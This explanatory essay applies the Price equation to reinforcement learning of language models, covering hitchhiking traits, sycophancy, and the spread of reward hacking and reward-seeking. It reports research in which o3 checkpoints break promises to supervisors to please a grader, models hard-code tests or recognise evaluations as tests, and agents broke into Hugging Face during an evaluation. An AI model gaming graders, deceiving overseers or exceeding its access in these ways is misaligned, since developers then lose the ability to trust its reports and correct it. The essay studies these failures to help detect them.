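The reward ignores greetings, but 80% of the correct answers started with one, compared with 40% of the wrong answers. The greeting is therefore a hitchhiking trait, which spreads because it is correlated with correctness. Half the answers were correct, and correct answers have a relative weight of 1.5 and wrong answers 0.5, so the selection term is (0.4 × 1.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) − 0.6 = 0.1. This accounts for the whole rise in the share of answers with a greeting, from 60% to 70%.

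The within-unit term is zero because even a large update to the model doesn't change the text of a given output. An answer that opens with a greeting still opens with one after the update. The term is also zero for any other trait that we can score from the prompt and output alone, as long as we keep the same scoring rule.

### A trait that has no effect on the reward

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulation small enough to calculate exactly. It uses a table of probabilities instead of a language model, and has 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, or 8,192 prompt-action pairs. Each pair has a hidden quality that determines its chance of earning a reward. Each pair also either has or lacks a trait that never affects the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how strongly it was associated with quality. They then ran 2,000 GRPO updates, each with 64 prompts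 and eight sampled actions per prompt.

Average reward rose the same way in every version because the reward rule never changed. The trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with low quality. We know the trait did not cause its own spread because the programmers gave it no effect, but we can rarely be that certain in real training.

The sum of the selection terms matched the trait's change exactly, apart from rounding. The researchers also estimated each term from a random sample of pairs, as they would have to for a language model. With at least 64 pairs per update, the estimated total change was off by at most 0.005 at the end of training. With smaller samples, it was off by up to 0.024.

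### Hints that were right half the time

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, on arithmetic questions with four options. One version of the training had no hints. In the others, each prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B", that was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, whether or not the answer agreed with the hint. Each version had three runs of 100 updates, and in each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

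To measure how much the model relied on hints, Soubki and colleagues used 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They counted how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the hint suggested another. The result is 0 if the hint makes no difference and 1 if the model always copies it.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other versions, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The researchers also estimated the change from the selection terms, one for each version of the hint, and the average estimate for each training condition came within 0.033 of the measured change.

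A simple calculation fits this pattern. A model that copies every hint is right as often as the hints are. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so copying does no better than guessing when the hints are 25% accurate, and worse when they are 10% accurate. At 50% accuracy, copying does better unless the model can solve at least half the questions itself. The answers could contain at most 16 pieces of text, which left the model little room to work through the questions.

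Following hints is therefore not quite like the trait in the table. It helped the model earn rewards, so in Sober's terms there was probably selection *for* it. Soubki and colleagues still count it as hitchhiking, because their definition covers any trait that the reward does not explicitly target. The reward scored every answer accurately, but it was a poor proxy for arithmetic skill. A model that always copies the hints scores 90% when 90% of them are right, but it would score zero on the test questions, where every hint is wrong.

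### Features inside a model

In the third experiment, the traits were patterns in the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a larger model. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity down into thousands of features, each of which responds to some texts and not others. The researchers scored each output for a feature by the feature's strongest response anywhere in the text. They chose 15 features, without needing to know what any of them represented: the five most strongly correlated with correct answers before training, the five most strongly correlated with wrong answers, and five controls with almost no correlation with correctness.

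They trained the model on grade-school math problems for 20 updates, in three runs. Features associated with correct answers generally became stronger and those associated with wrong answers weaker, while the controls changed little overall. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates. The model kept improving after that, and the proportion of correct answers in training rose from 16% to 63%.

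For the ten features related to correctness, the estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98. The slope of the line relating them was 1.02, where 1 would mean that the estimates were the right size on average. Both figures exclude the controls.

An internal feature can respond differently to the same text after an update, so its within-unit term may not be zero. The researchers made it zero by training only the model's layers above the one they measured, so a given text produced the same reading throughout training. They acknowledge that freezing the lower layers may be impractical in real training.

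In a further experiment, they trained every layer. For one feature that initially went with correct answers, the two terms had opposite signs over the first three updates:

| Run | Selection | Within-unit | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.097 | −0.143 | −0.046 |
| 2 | +0.106 | −0.157 | −0.051 |
| 3 | +0.096 | −0.154 | −0.057 |

The outputs that became more common had strongly activated the feature in the original model, but they activated it more weakly in the updated model. Someone who watched only the average activation might conclude that training had selected against the feature. The negative within-unit term is hard to interpret because the model may represent the concept less strongly, or it may now represent it by a different pattern that the old detector partly misses.

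The average size of the within-unit term was 55% of the average size of the total change for the five features associated with correct answers, and 2% for the five associated with wrong answers.

### An exact equation and a sampled estimate

The correlation of 0.98 is a test of the sampling estimate, not of the Price equation, which can't fail here because its two sides are the same quantity written in different ways. A language model has far too many possible outputs to list, so Soubki and colleagues sampled 512 outputs from the old model for each update. They calculated how much more or less probable the new model made each one, and used these ratios as the relative fitnesses. For comparison, they took fresh samples from both models and measured the change in the average directly.

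The match shows that a sample of old outputs, reweighted in this way, gives a good estimate of the new average. A large mismatch might have exposed a mistake, as it probably did in Mirmomeni and colleagues' work on digital organisms. But the estimate would work just as well if the reward were random, because the reward isn't in the equation. The estimate also requires the updated model's probabilities, so it can't forecast an update. Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting and say that forecasting would need further assumptions.

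The other findings are more informative about training, because the Price equation would have balanced even if the features associated with correct answers had weakened or the model had ignored accurate hints.

The estimate becomes unreliable when an update changes the model a lot, because a few sampled outputs then carry most of the weight. Over the first three updates of the experiment that trained every layer, the 512 outputs were equivalent to only about 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. The table above is based on fresh outputs from both models, which avoids this problem. For one of the controls, the fresh outputs gave a selection term of −0.14 in the first run, compared with −0.05 from reweighting.

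### Prompts or outputs as the units

Any change in a trait of the text is selection when the units are prompt–output pairs, but it can be entirely within-unit when the units are prompts. Suppose a test uses two prompts equally often. An update raises the share of answers with a greeting from 60% to 70% on the first prompt and from 20% to 40% on the second, so the average rises from 40% to 55%. The two prompts are still used equally often, so both have a relative fitness of 1 and the selection term is zero. The within-unit term is (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points.

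The nested decomposition reconciles the two answers. The change within each prompt comes from selection among its outputs, just as lab D's rise came from selection between its lines of research. If we treat the whole model as the only unit, all 15 points are again within-unit change.

This result for prompts depends on keeping their weights fixed, as Soubki and colleagues did with their test questions. If the first prompt makes up 80% of the later test, the average rises to (0.8 × 70) + (0.2 × 40) = 64%. The prompts' relative fitnesses are then 1.6 and 0.4, and the total splits as follows:

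| Unit | Selection | Within-unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt–output pair | 24 points | 0 | 24 points |
| Prompt | 12 points | 12 points | 24 points |
| Whole model | 0 | 24 points | 24 points |

Only half of this rise comes from the model answering the same prompts differently. This can't be seen from the shares of prompt-output pairs, because a pair's share can grow either when its prompt becomes more common or when the model gives that output to the prompt more often.

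As with the labs, separating selection from within-unit change does not show whether gaming occurred. If a model learned to flatter its graders, the change would also appear only as selection among outputs.

### The gradient version

There is also a version of the equation for the model's weights. The gradient of the reward, ∇R, is a list that shows how fast the average reward would rise if we increased each weight slightly. The gradient of a trait, ∇T, gives the same information for the trait's average level, T. The simplest training rule moves the weights a small distance η along ∇R, and the trait then changes by approximately

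ΔT ≈ η ∇T · ∇R

The dot means that we multiply the two numbers for each weight and add the products. Suppose a model has two weights, with ∇R = (2, 1) and ∇T = (1, −1). The sum is (2 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 1, so with η = 0.01 the trait rises by about 0.01, even though the update uses only the reward gradient. If ∇T were (−1, 2), the sum would be zero and a small step would leave the trait almost unchanged. The sum corresponds to the covariance in the Price equation, and it is positive when weight changes that raise the reward also tend to raise the trait.

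Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows how the two versions are related. He starts with a population of parameter values, such as alternative settings for a model's weights. For a single parameter, the selection term is again the variance times the slope of fitness. With many parameters, a table of variances and covariances replaces the variance, and a list of slopes replaces the slope. As the settings cluster more closely around their average, the slopes approach the gradient and the variances shrink towards zero, so something else has to determine the size and direction of the step. In the simplest training rule this is the constant η, while other rules depend on how the gradient changes. Frank puts other influences, such as momentum from earlier steps, in a separate term that corresponds to the within-unit term.

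The units in this version are whole settings of the weights, so it divides up a different population from the version for outputs. An ordinary training run has only one setting at a time, so the ordinary Price equation would treat that setting as a single unit and put all of its change in the within-unit term.

### Forecasting which traits will spread

Forecasting a trait requires a rule that connects rewards to later probabilities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for GRPO that is inspired by population genetics. Let π be the fraction of outputs that show some behavior. Let g be the behavior's selective advantage, which is the average reward of outputs with the behavior minus the average reward of outputs without it, measured in within-group standard deviations.

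Advantages average zero within a group, so outputs with the behavior have an average advantage of g(1 − π) and the others have −gπ. The push that each kind of output gets depends on its average advantage and on how often the model samples it. With a constant c for the training recipe, the pushes are cπg(1 − π) and −c(1 − π)gπ. The behavior's log-odds, L, is the logarithm of π / (1 − π), and it changes by the difference between the two pushes:

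ΔL ≈ 2cgπ(1 − π)

A behavior spreads if its g is positive and declines if its g is negative. A rare behavior changes slowly at first because the model seldom produces it. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 at π = 0.5 and about 0.01 at π = 0.01, so for the same advantage, the log-odds change about 25 times more slowly at π = 0.01.

Reflection AI measured π and g from a few dozen groups of scored answers before reinforcement learning began, and estimated c from one completed run. A related equation predicts that the average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within groups. (In Fisher's theorem the rise is proportional to the variance, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation.) Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in components of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. A simpler prediction, based on the best result the model could reach in several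 attempts, correlated at 0.46.

The forecasts could have been wrong, so they test the equation. The correlation of 0.79 is for the reward itself. For untargeted traits, Reflection AI reports that its equation correctly predicted whether unwanted behaviors would become more or less common under different reward functions. The company used such forecasts to reduce unnecessary formatting and answers that followed a rigid template.

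One trait can displace another even when both earn the same reward. A toy model from the research group Geodesic has two equally successful ways to do a task and a third way that fails. The update to each depends on both its probability and its advantage. Suppose the model uses style A 30% of the time and style B 10%, and otherwise fails. If success earns 1 point and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.4 and both styles have an advantage of 0.6 (without dividing by the standard deviation). The updates are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.24 for failure. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the model uses A about 38% of the time and B about 11%. A's share of the successful outputs has risen from 75% to 77%, and it keeps rising with further steps.

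Chance has a similar effect. When Geodesic started the two successful styles at equal probabilities and used small groups and large steps, different runs ended with very different mixes. The style the model happened to try more often early on gained an advantage in later steps. Geodesic cautions that toy models don't prove that large language models behave this way.

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an output can become more likely because similar outputs earned rewards elsewhere. The forecasts leave this out because they also assume that a behavior's probability depends only on its own rewards. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that choose between a familiar action, using a key, and a less familiar one, using a hammer. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching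 to the hammer under that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

Such transfer can be a nuisance for developers. Some of Reflection AI's training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. The company noticed the model also asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. To discourage this, it added two automatic graders, which lowered the reward for padding an answer and for withholding one, and the unnecessary questions became less common.

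### When the reward pays for the trait itself

In the arithmetic experiment, copying a hint earned no reward unless the answer was correct. In other cases, the reward itself favors the unwanted trait. To tell these cases apart, we can change the trait while keeping the rest of the answer the same, and check whether the reward changes.

Soubki and colleagues open their discussion of hitchhiking with the long-tailed widowbird, whose longer-tailed males attract more mates. But when the biologist Malte Andersson artificially lengthened some males' tails, those males had more mating success, so long tails seem to attract females directly. Their other example illustrates hitchhiking better. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

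Rewards that come from human opinion are especially likely to favor a trait directly. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to favor agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They consider an idealized form of training that raises the reward but penalizes moving far from the original policy. It multiplies each output's probability by

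w = e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the reward, β is the strength of the training, and Z is the average of e^(βr) under the original policy, which makes w average 1. The change in any trait z of the outputs is then

Δz̄ = Cov(z, e^(βr)) / Z

This is the selection term with fitness defined in terms of the reward. When β is small, the change is approximately β Cov(z, r).

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time. The reward model gives 1.2 points for agreeing and 1.0 for correcting. After training, the model agrees about 45% of the time with β = 1 and about 64% with β = 5. In the arithmetic experiment, hints that were 25% accurate were enough to keep hint-following near zero. Better questions would not help here, because the reward model scores agreeing with the mistake higher than correcting it.

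To see how often real reward models score sycophantic answers higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several answers from another model, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

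One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that shows the trait. Soubki and colleagues suggest this for hitchhiking traits too. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. In the example, this penalty is 0.2 points, the difference between the two rewards, and the model keeps agreeing 40% of the time. The penalty requires an automatic detector for the trait. The detector's score is another proxy, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's errors.

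Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and other mythical creatures unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward meant for good answers accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to answers given without that personality.

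OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company's remedies were to retire the Nerdy personality in March, remove the faulty reward and filter creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

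With personalities as the units, retiring Nerdy falls under the selection term, while the later rise in goblin mentions in GPT-5.5 falls under the within-unit term because it occurred within the personalities that remained. The Decoder reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the rest. If its users had switched to the other personalities and nothing else had changed, retiring it would have cut the average number of mentions per response by about 66%, entirely through selection.

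## Reward hacking and reward-seeking during training

The goblin metaphors spread because a reward happened to favor them, which could happen even if the models knew nothing about the reward. Other flaws look more deliberate. For example, a model that has to write a working program may instead hard-code the tests, writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Training may simply have reinforced this habit, or the model may be gaming the tests because it expects a higher score. The program looks the same in both cases.

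### Cheating with and without a motive

A grader is whatever scores a model's output, such as a set of tests or another model. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task. Reward-seeking means choosing what to do by what the model believes its grader will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples to show that each can occur without the other:

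| | No reward-seeking | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| No reward hacking | The model solves the task without thinking about reward | The model could hard-code the tests but expects a grader to catch it |
| Reward hacking | A game-playing program steers a boat in circles | The model hard-codes the tests because it expects a higher reward |

In a boat-racing game, a program learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. The program had no concept of a grader, so it was not reward-seeking.

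If a model avoids hard-coding only because it expects to be caught, it still writes good programs, and nobody could tell its motive from them. Meinke warns that such a model may misbehave once it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool. Meinke's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Training had surely never rewarded that particular break-in, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores.

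The Price equation can't distinguish the two motives if we apply it to a model's outputs. Suppose that training raises the share of programs that hard-code the tests from 10% to 40% in each of two models. As with any trait of the text, all of the change is selection, so the selection term is 30 points for both models. Now suppose we could change what each model believes about its grader:

| | Believes the grader rewards any program that passes | Believes the grader penalizes hard-coding | Average |
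|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Second model | 70% | 10% | 40% |

The first model has a habit that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the grader, while the second is reward-seeking. Their training records could still be identical, including the relative fitness of every output.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but counting mentions of the grader in this text is an imperfect way to measure reward-seeking. A model can act on a belief without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it finally does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested two saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model on tasks meant to reveal reward-seeking. The copies mentioned the grader in 30–32% of cases and acted to satisfy it in 39–42%.

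### Separating the pressures in training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that change how common a trait is, and tests it on several models and training methods. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and van der Weij and colleagues want measurements to provide a shared basis for comparing and testing them. Identifying the pressures behind misaligned traits would also help developers address the root cause.

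To find out which pressure changed a model's outputs, we have to divide the Price equation's selection term further. One simple way is to start from the term's approximation for small updates, β Cov(z, r), where z is the trait, r is the reward and β is the strength of training. If the reward is the sum of two graders' scores, the covariance is the sum of the trait's covariances with each score.

Suppose 20% of a model's programs hard-code the tests. The hard-coded programs always pass, the others pass half the time, and a pass earns 1 point. A second grader reads the code and gives 0.2 points to hard-coded programs and 0.5 to the rest. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance with reward is the share of programs with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in average reward between the two groups. The tests contribute 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, and the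 second grader contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.048. With β = 0.1, the tests alone would increase hard-coding by about 0.8 percentage points, and the second grader reduces this increase to about 0.3.

A developer could use this calculation to decide which grader to fix. The result would be the same whether or not the model had learned that the tests were flawed.

### An early warning in protein design

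*PRICE-RL* describes a reinforcement learning algorithm, also called PRICE-RL, that designs biological sequences such as proteins. It splits each update into two parts. The first, gS, changes the probabilities of sequences that the model already produces, and the algorithm's designers call it selection. The second, gT, moves the model toward new kinds of sequences, and they call it transmission. The algorithm tracks the ratio

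ρ = |gS| / (|gS| + |gT|)

Here the bars stand for the size of each part. If the first part has size 3 and the second has size 1, the ratio is 0.75. A controller keeps the ratio close to a target that depends on how similar the rewards of neighboring sequences are.

This "transmission" is not the within-unit term as we have used it, because no sequence changes its own score. Suppose an update changes the probabilities of three sequences as follows:

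| Sequence | Before | After | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.399 | 0.300 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.200 | 200 |

The update moves the model toward C, which it had rarely sampled, and PRICE-RL assigns this kind of change to transmission. But if the units are sequences, C's growth belongs in the selection term, because its score is unchanged and its share is much larger. If C had been impossible before the update, it would have no ancestor, and we would need Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's extra term for newcomers. The move is a within-unit change only if we treat C as a mutated descendant of A or B. Biologists often treat mutants this way, which may explain the name "transmission".

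The designers also use the ratio as a warning of reward hacking. They gave the algorithm a deliberately weak proxy as its reward and ran the experiment 16 times from different random starting points. In every run, the ratio triggered a warning before the proxy's variance did, by an average of 18.6 rounds. The warning still worked with a good deal of noise in the model that stood in for real measurements.

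Success in all 16 runs is encouraging, but a method that fails in one run in six would still have about a 5% chance of that result. The 18.6-round lead is measured from another alarm, not from when the designs began to get worse. Before relying on the ratio, a developer would want to know how often it triggers a warning when the proxy is sound.

On a set of 149,361 variants of the protein GB1, PRICE-RL matched AdaLead, a competing search method, after 500 tests of candidate sequences and beat it by 12.4% after 8,000. It also works on the piece-by-piece updates of language models, where the two parts still add up to the whole update. But a program can exploit a weak proxy for protein quality without representing the proxy, like the program that steered the boat. A warning of this kind therefore shows that the search may be going wrong, and we need other evidence to say that a model is reward-seeking.

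### Teaching models what the grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran the kind of experiment that separated our two imaginary models. A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, so the researchers taught models that the grader rewarded one behavior while some other authority wanted another.

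Two copies of the same model were each trained on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The prompt could have stated the grader's preference, but models might not believe it, and capable models may recognize it as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. Another, GPT-5.5, treated the contrast between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote code in the style the users wanted. Models are less likely to recognize the test if they learn the grader's preference from training documents.

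The main results come from checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 answers.

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
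| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two sets of documents give the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative difference, and one that weighed both equally or ignored both would have a difference of zero. The late checkpoint sided strongly with the grader, sometimes after acknowledging the conflict in its reasoning.

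The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards completion as it did before reading any documents. After reading that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, but this may last only as long as the model expects a reward for honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect, regardless of who the documents said wanted it.

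To check whether later checkpoints were simply better at applying what they read, the researchers also taught models about preferences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared several pairs of authorities on 14 sets of coding tasks. When a pair included the grader, the model increasingly sided with the grader over the run, though more so on some sets of tasks than on others. When neither authority was the grader, the balance between the two changed little. A general improvement in applying documents would not easily explain why only the grader gained influence.

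Using the quotation marks a grader prefers is harmless, so those results show reward-seeking but not gaming. The broken promises are closer to gaming, because the model sacrifices something its developers want to get the reward it expects. The experiment assigned the beliefs, so it also avoids the main weakness of records such as doctors' blood pressure readings, where we have to infer what people believed.

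Reward hacking seems to make models more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This suggests that training did more than reinforce particular tricks, because the model also became much more responsive to new information about graders.

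These experiments do not show why a model seeks approval. As OpenAI notes in its post on the study, a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The results also apply only to particular kinds of tasks. A model might think about graders when it writes code, because the task resembles its training, but follow ordinary habits in conversation.

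### A failed replication and an earlier sign

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer to a math problem is right). The effect did not replicate. This training did not make Olmo 3 side more with its grader.

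The null result comes from a course project, but its code, documents and results are public, so others can check them. It is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards always makes a model reward-seeking. It doesn't contradict the findings for o3, because the two models were trained differently. With only one model of each kind, we can't tell whether the amount of training, the mix of tasks or the model's initial abilities caused the difference.

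Signs of gaming can also appear before a model cheats much. In coding tasks with exploitable tests, models in training learn to judge whether a program is correct, to predict whether the tests will accept it, and to reason about cases where the two differ. These skills develop in stages before regular cheating begins, and a model's score on questions that measure them predicts when regular cheating will start and how severe it will become.

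If the evaluator changes, the model uses these skills to exploit whatever gap still earns a reward. The skills also persist when a reward for truly correct programs suppresses open cheating. Blocking the associated activity patterns inside the model reduces cheating, which suggests that the skills help cause it.

The Price equation for the rate of cheating would show little change early in training, because there is little cheating to measure, so we would have to measure the skills themselves. Having those skills would still not prove a motive, since a model could know exactly which wrong answers a test accepts and never submit one. The evidence is stronger when combined with an experiment that changes the model's beliefs about the grader.

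### How training could select for reward-seeking

o3 could have come to follow its grader without anyone at OpenAI wanting it to. In the behavioral selection model, a theory of how AI systems acquire their motives, a motive becomes more common if it leads to behavior that causes training to reinforce it. The result also depends on how likely the motive was at the start. "Motive" here means a pattern in how the AI system's outputs depend on its inputs, which doesn't have to be stored in a distinct part of the system.

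The formula from the analysis of sycophancy illustrates this. Training multiplies each share by e^(βr) and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose a model acts to please its grader 1% of the time and otherwise tries to do the intended task. The grader has flaws, so pleasing it earns 1.0 points on average and doing the task earns 0.8. After training with β = 10, the model acts to please its grader about 7% of the time. This rises to 36% with β = 20 and 80% with β = 30.

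If the grader were perfect, both motives would earn 1.0 points, so the selection term for the motive would be zero and the share of grader-pleasing would stay at 1% however long training continued. This is why Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove. The usual remedy for a bad proxy is to add examples where the proxy and the goal differ, so that following the proxy earns less. But a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgment also scores well on the new examples, so training does not select against the motive.

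The variety of tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking competes with behaviors that earn high rewards without aiming for them. Reward-seeking can start out less likely and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the starting probability against the diversity needed.

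A simple count, separate from that model, shows how such a line can arise. Suppose training uses 10,000 answers. In each environment (a type of task with its own grader), the model uses some local trick in 20% of its answers and tries to work out what the grader rewards in only 0.1%. Both approaches earn the same reward per use. As in Reflection AI's rule, how strongly training reinforces a behavior depends on how often the model tries it.

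| Environments | Answers in each | Uses of each local trick | Uses of grader-pleasing overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 200 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

A trick that works in one environment earns nothing in the others, but working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all of them. With more than 200 environments, training therefore reinforces this general strategy more than any single trick. If the general strategy started out ten times rarer, the threshold would be 2,000 environments.

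The count covers only the start of training, before these percentages change. It also assumes that what the model learns about pleasing one grader carries over fully to the next. With less transfer, a general strategy would have less of an advantage. But reasoning about the reward may help a model find better ways to earn it, so grader-pleasing could improve faster than the tricks.

Trait Selection Decomposition likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because they compare earlier and later stages of a single run. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same number of answers, drawn from either a few environments or many, and then change the copies' beliefs about the grader.

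A general strategy doesn't have to be harmful. Honestly trying to do what the developers intend also works across many environments, and it loses to reward-seeking only where the two earn different rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favor about equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. One way to help well-intentioned motives compete with reward-seeking is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw in the training environment is acceptable. A model that exploits it is then following instructions, so training no longer rewards disobedience. Højmark and colleagues caution that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

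### Selection that produces a gamer

If training makes reward-seeking more common, selection and gaming can both explain the same cheating. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, distinguishes changes in what motivates a model from changes in what it does, and describes how a high reward can strengthen a motive while also making the model better at the behavior that the motive produced. We can separate these changes with the nested decomposition, using motives as the units and the answers that each motive produces as their parts. Suppose training has this effect:

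| Motive | Share of answers before | Share after | Hard-coding rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the intended task | 80% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Please the grader | 20% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| All answers | 100% | 100% | 8% | 23% |

Hard-coding rises by 15 points. The selection term is (−0.2 × 5) + (0.2 × 20) = 3 points, because the model acts to please its grader more often. The within-unit term is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, because the model now hard-codes more often when it is trying to please its grader. If the units are answers instead, all 15 points are selection.

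For a real model, we could not fill in this table from the answers alone, because either motive can produce the same program. Experiments that change the model's beliefs can show that the second motive exists and roughly how much it matters, but not which motive produced each answer.

In the earlier example of lab D, the founder cut corners on purpose, and selection then spread the shortcuts to successors who used them in good faith. Here selection comes first and deliberate gaming follows. The algorithm that adjusts the weights has no aims, but it can reinforce reward-seeking until the model chooses its answers for the sake of the score.

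Whether a model hard-codes out of habit or to get reward affects what happens when developers repair a flawed test. A model with only the habit will keep hard-coding at first, and further training can make this rarer. A reward-seeking model may stop as soon as it learns of the repair, which looks like a quicker success, but it still has a reason to exploit the next flaw it finds. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a bad behavior may likewise change only what the model believes about particular graders and leave it still seeking reward.

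## Choosing among finished answers and models

Developers can also raise a score without training anything. They can have a model write several answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, release the best of several checkpoints, or test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. These choices don't change the answers or models themselves, so the whole change in the average comes from selection.

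If a model writes four answers that score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the proxy and we keep the one that scores 8, the selection term is 8 − 5 = 3 and the within-unit term is zero. We know in advance that the whole change belongs to the selection term, but not how much of the higher score reflects a better answer.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Let each candidate's proxy score z be its goal score h plus noise e, where h and e are independent and normally distributed. The noise is unrelated to the goal, so

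Cov(h, z) = Cov(h, h + e) = Var(h)

The best straight line for predicting h from z has a slope of Cov(h, z) / Var(z). With normal distributions, this line gives the expected goal score at every proxy score. If we choose candidates by z alone, then

expected goal gain = proxy gain × Var(h) / [Var(h) + Var(e)]

The goal therefore rises by a fraction of the proxy's gain equal to the goal's share of the proxy's variance. The rest of the proxy's gain widens the gap between the two, which is regressional Goodhart.

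The proxy gain increases with the number of candidates. On average, the highest of n draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by 0.56 standard deviations for n = 2, 1.54 for n = 10, 2.00 for n = 27 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. The table shows the expected result of picking the top scorer among 27 candidates when the noise variance is 1.

| Variance of the goal | Standard deviation of the proxy | Proxy gain | Goal gain | Increase in the gap |
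|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

In the last row, all 27 candidates are equally good, and the winner scores two standard deviations above the average only through luck. If we test it again, its new score will on average be no better than the others'. If we use that new score as its later value, the within-unit term cancels the selection term, as happened with the lucky parents in the model of Talyigás and colleagues. The within-unit term is therefore zero only if we keep using the original score.

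The goal never falls in this table. It can fall only when a high proxy score comes with less of something else that matters. *Constructing Goodhart* gives the example of a Soviet factory that managers judge by the number of nails it makes. The count is useful for deciding how many machines to install but not for choosing a mold, because smaller molds produce more nails, but the nails are too small to be useful. Such trade-offs are common in systems that people have already improved, because people have usually made the changes that had no drawback.

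### When more answers make the choice worse

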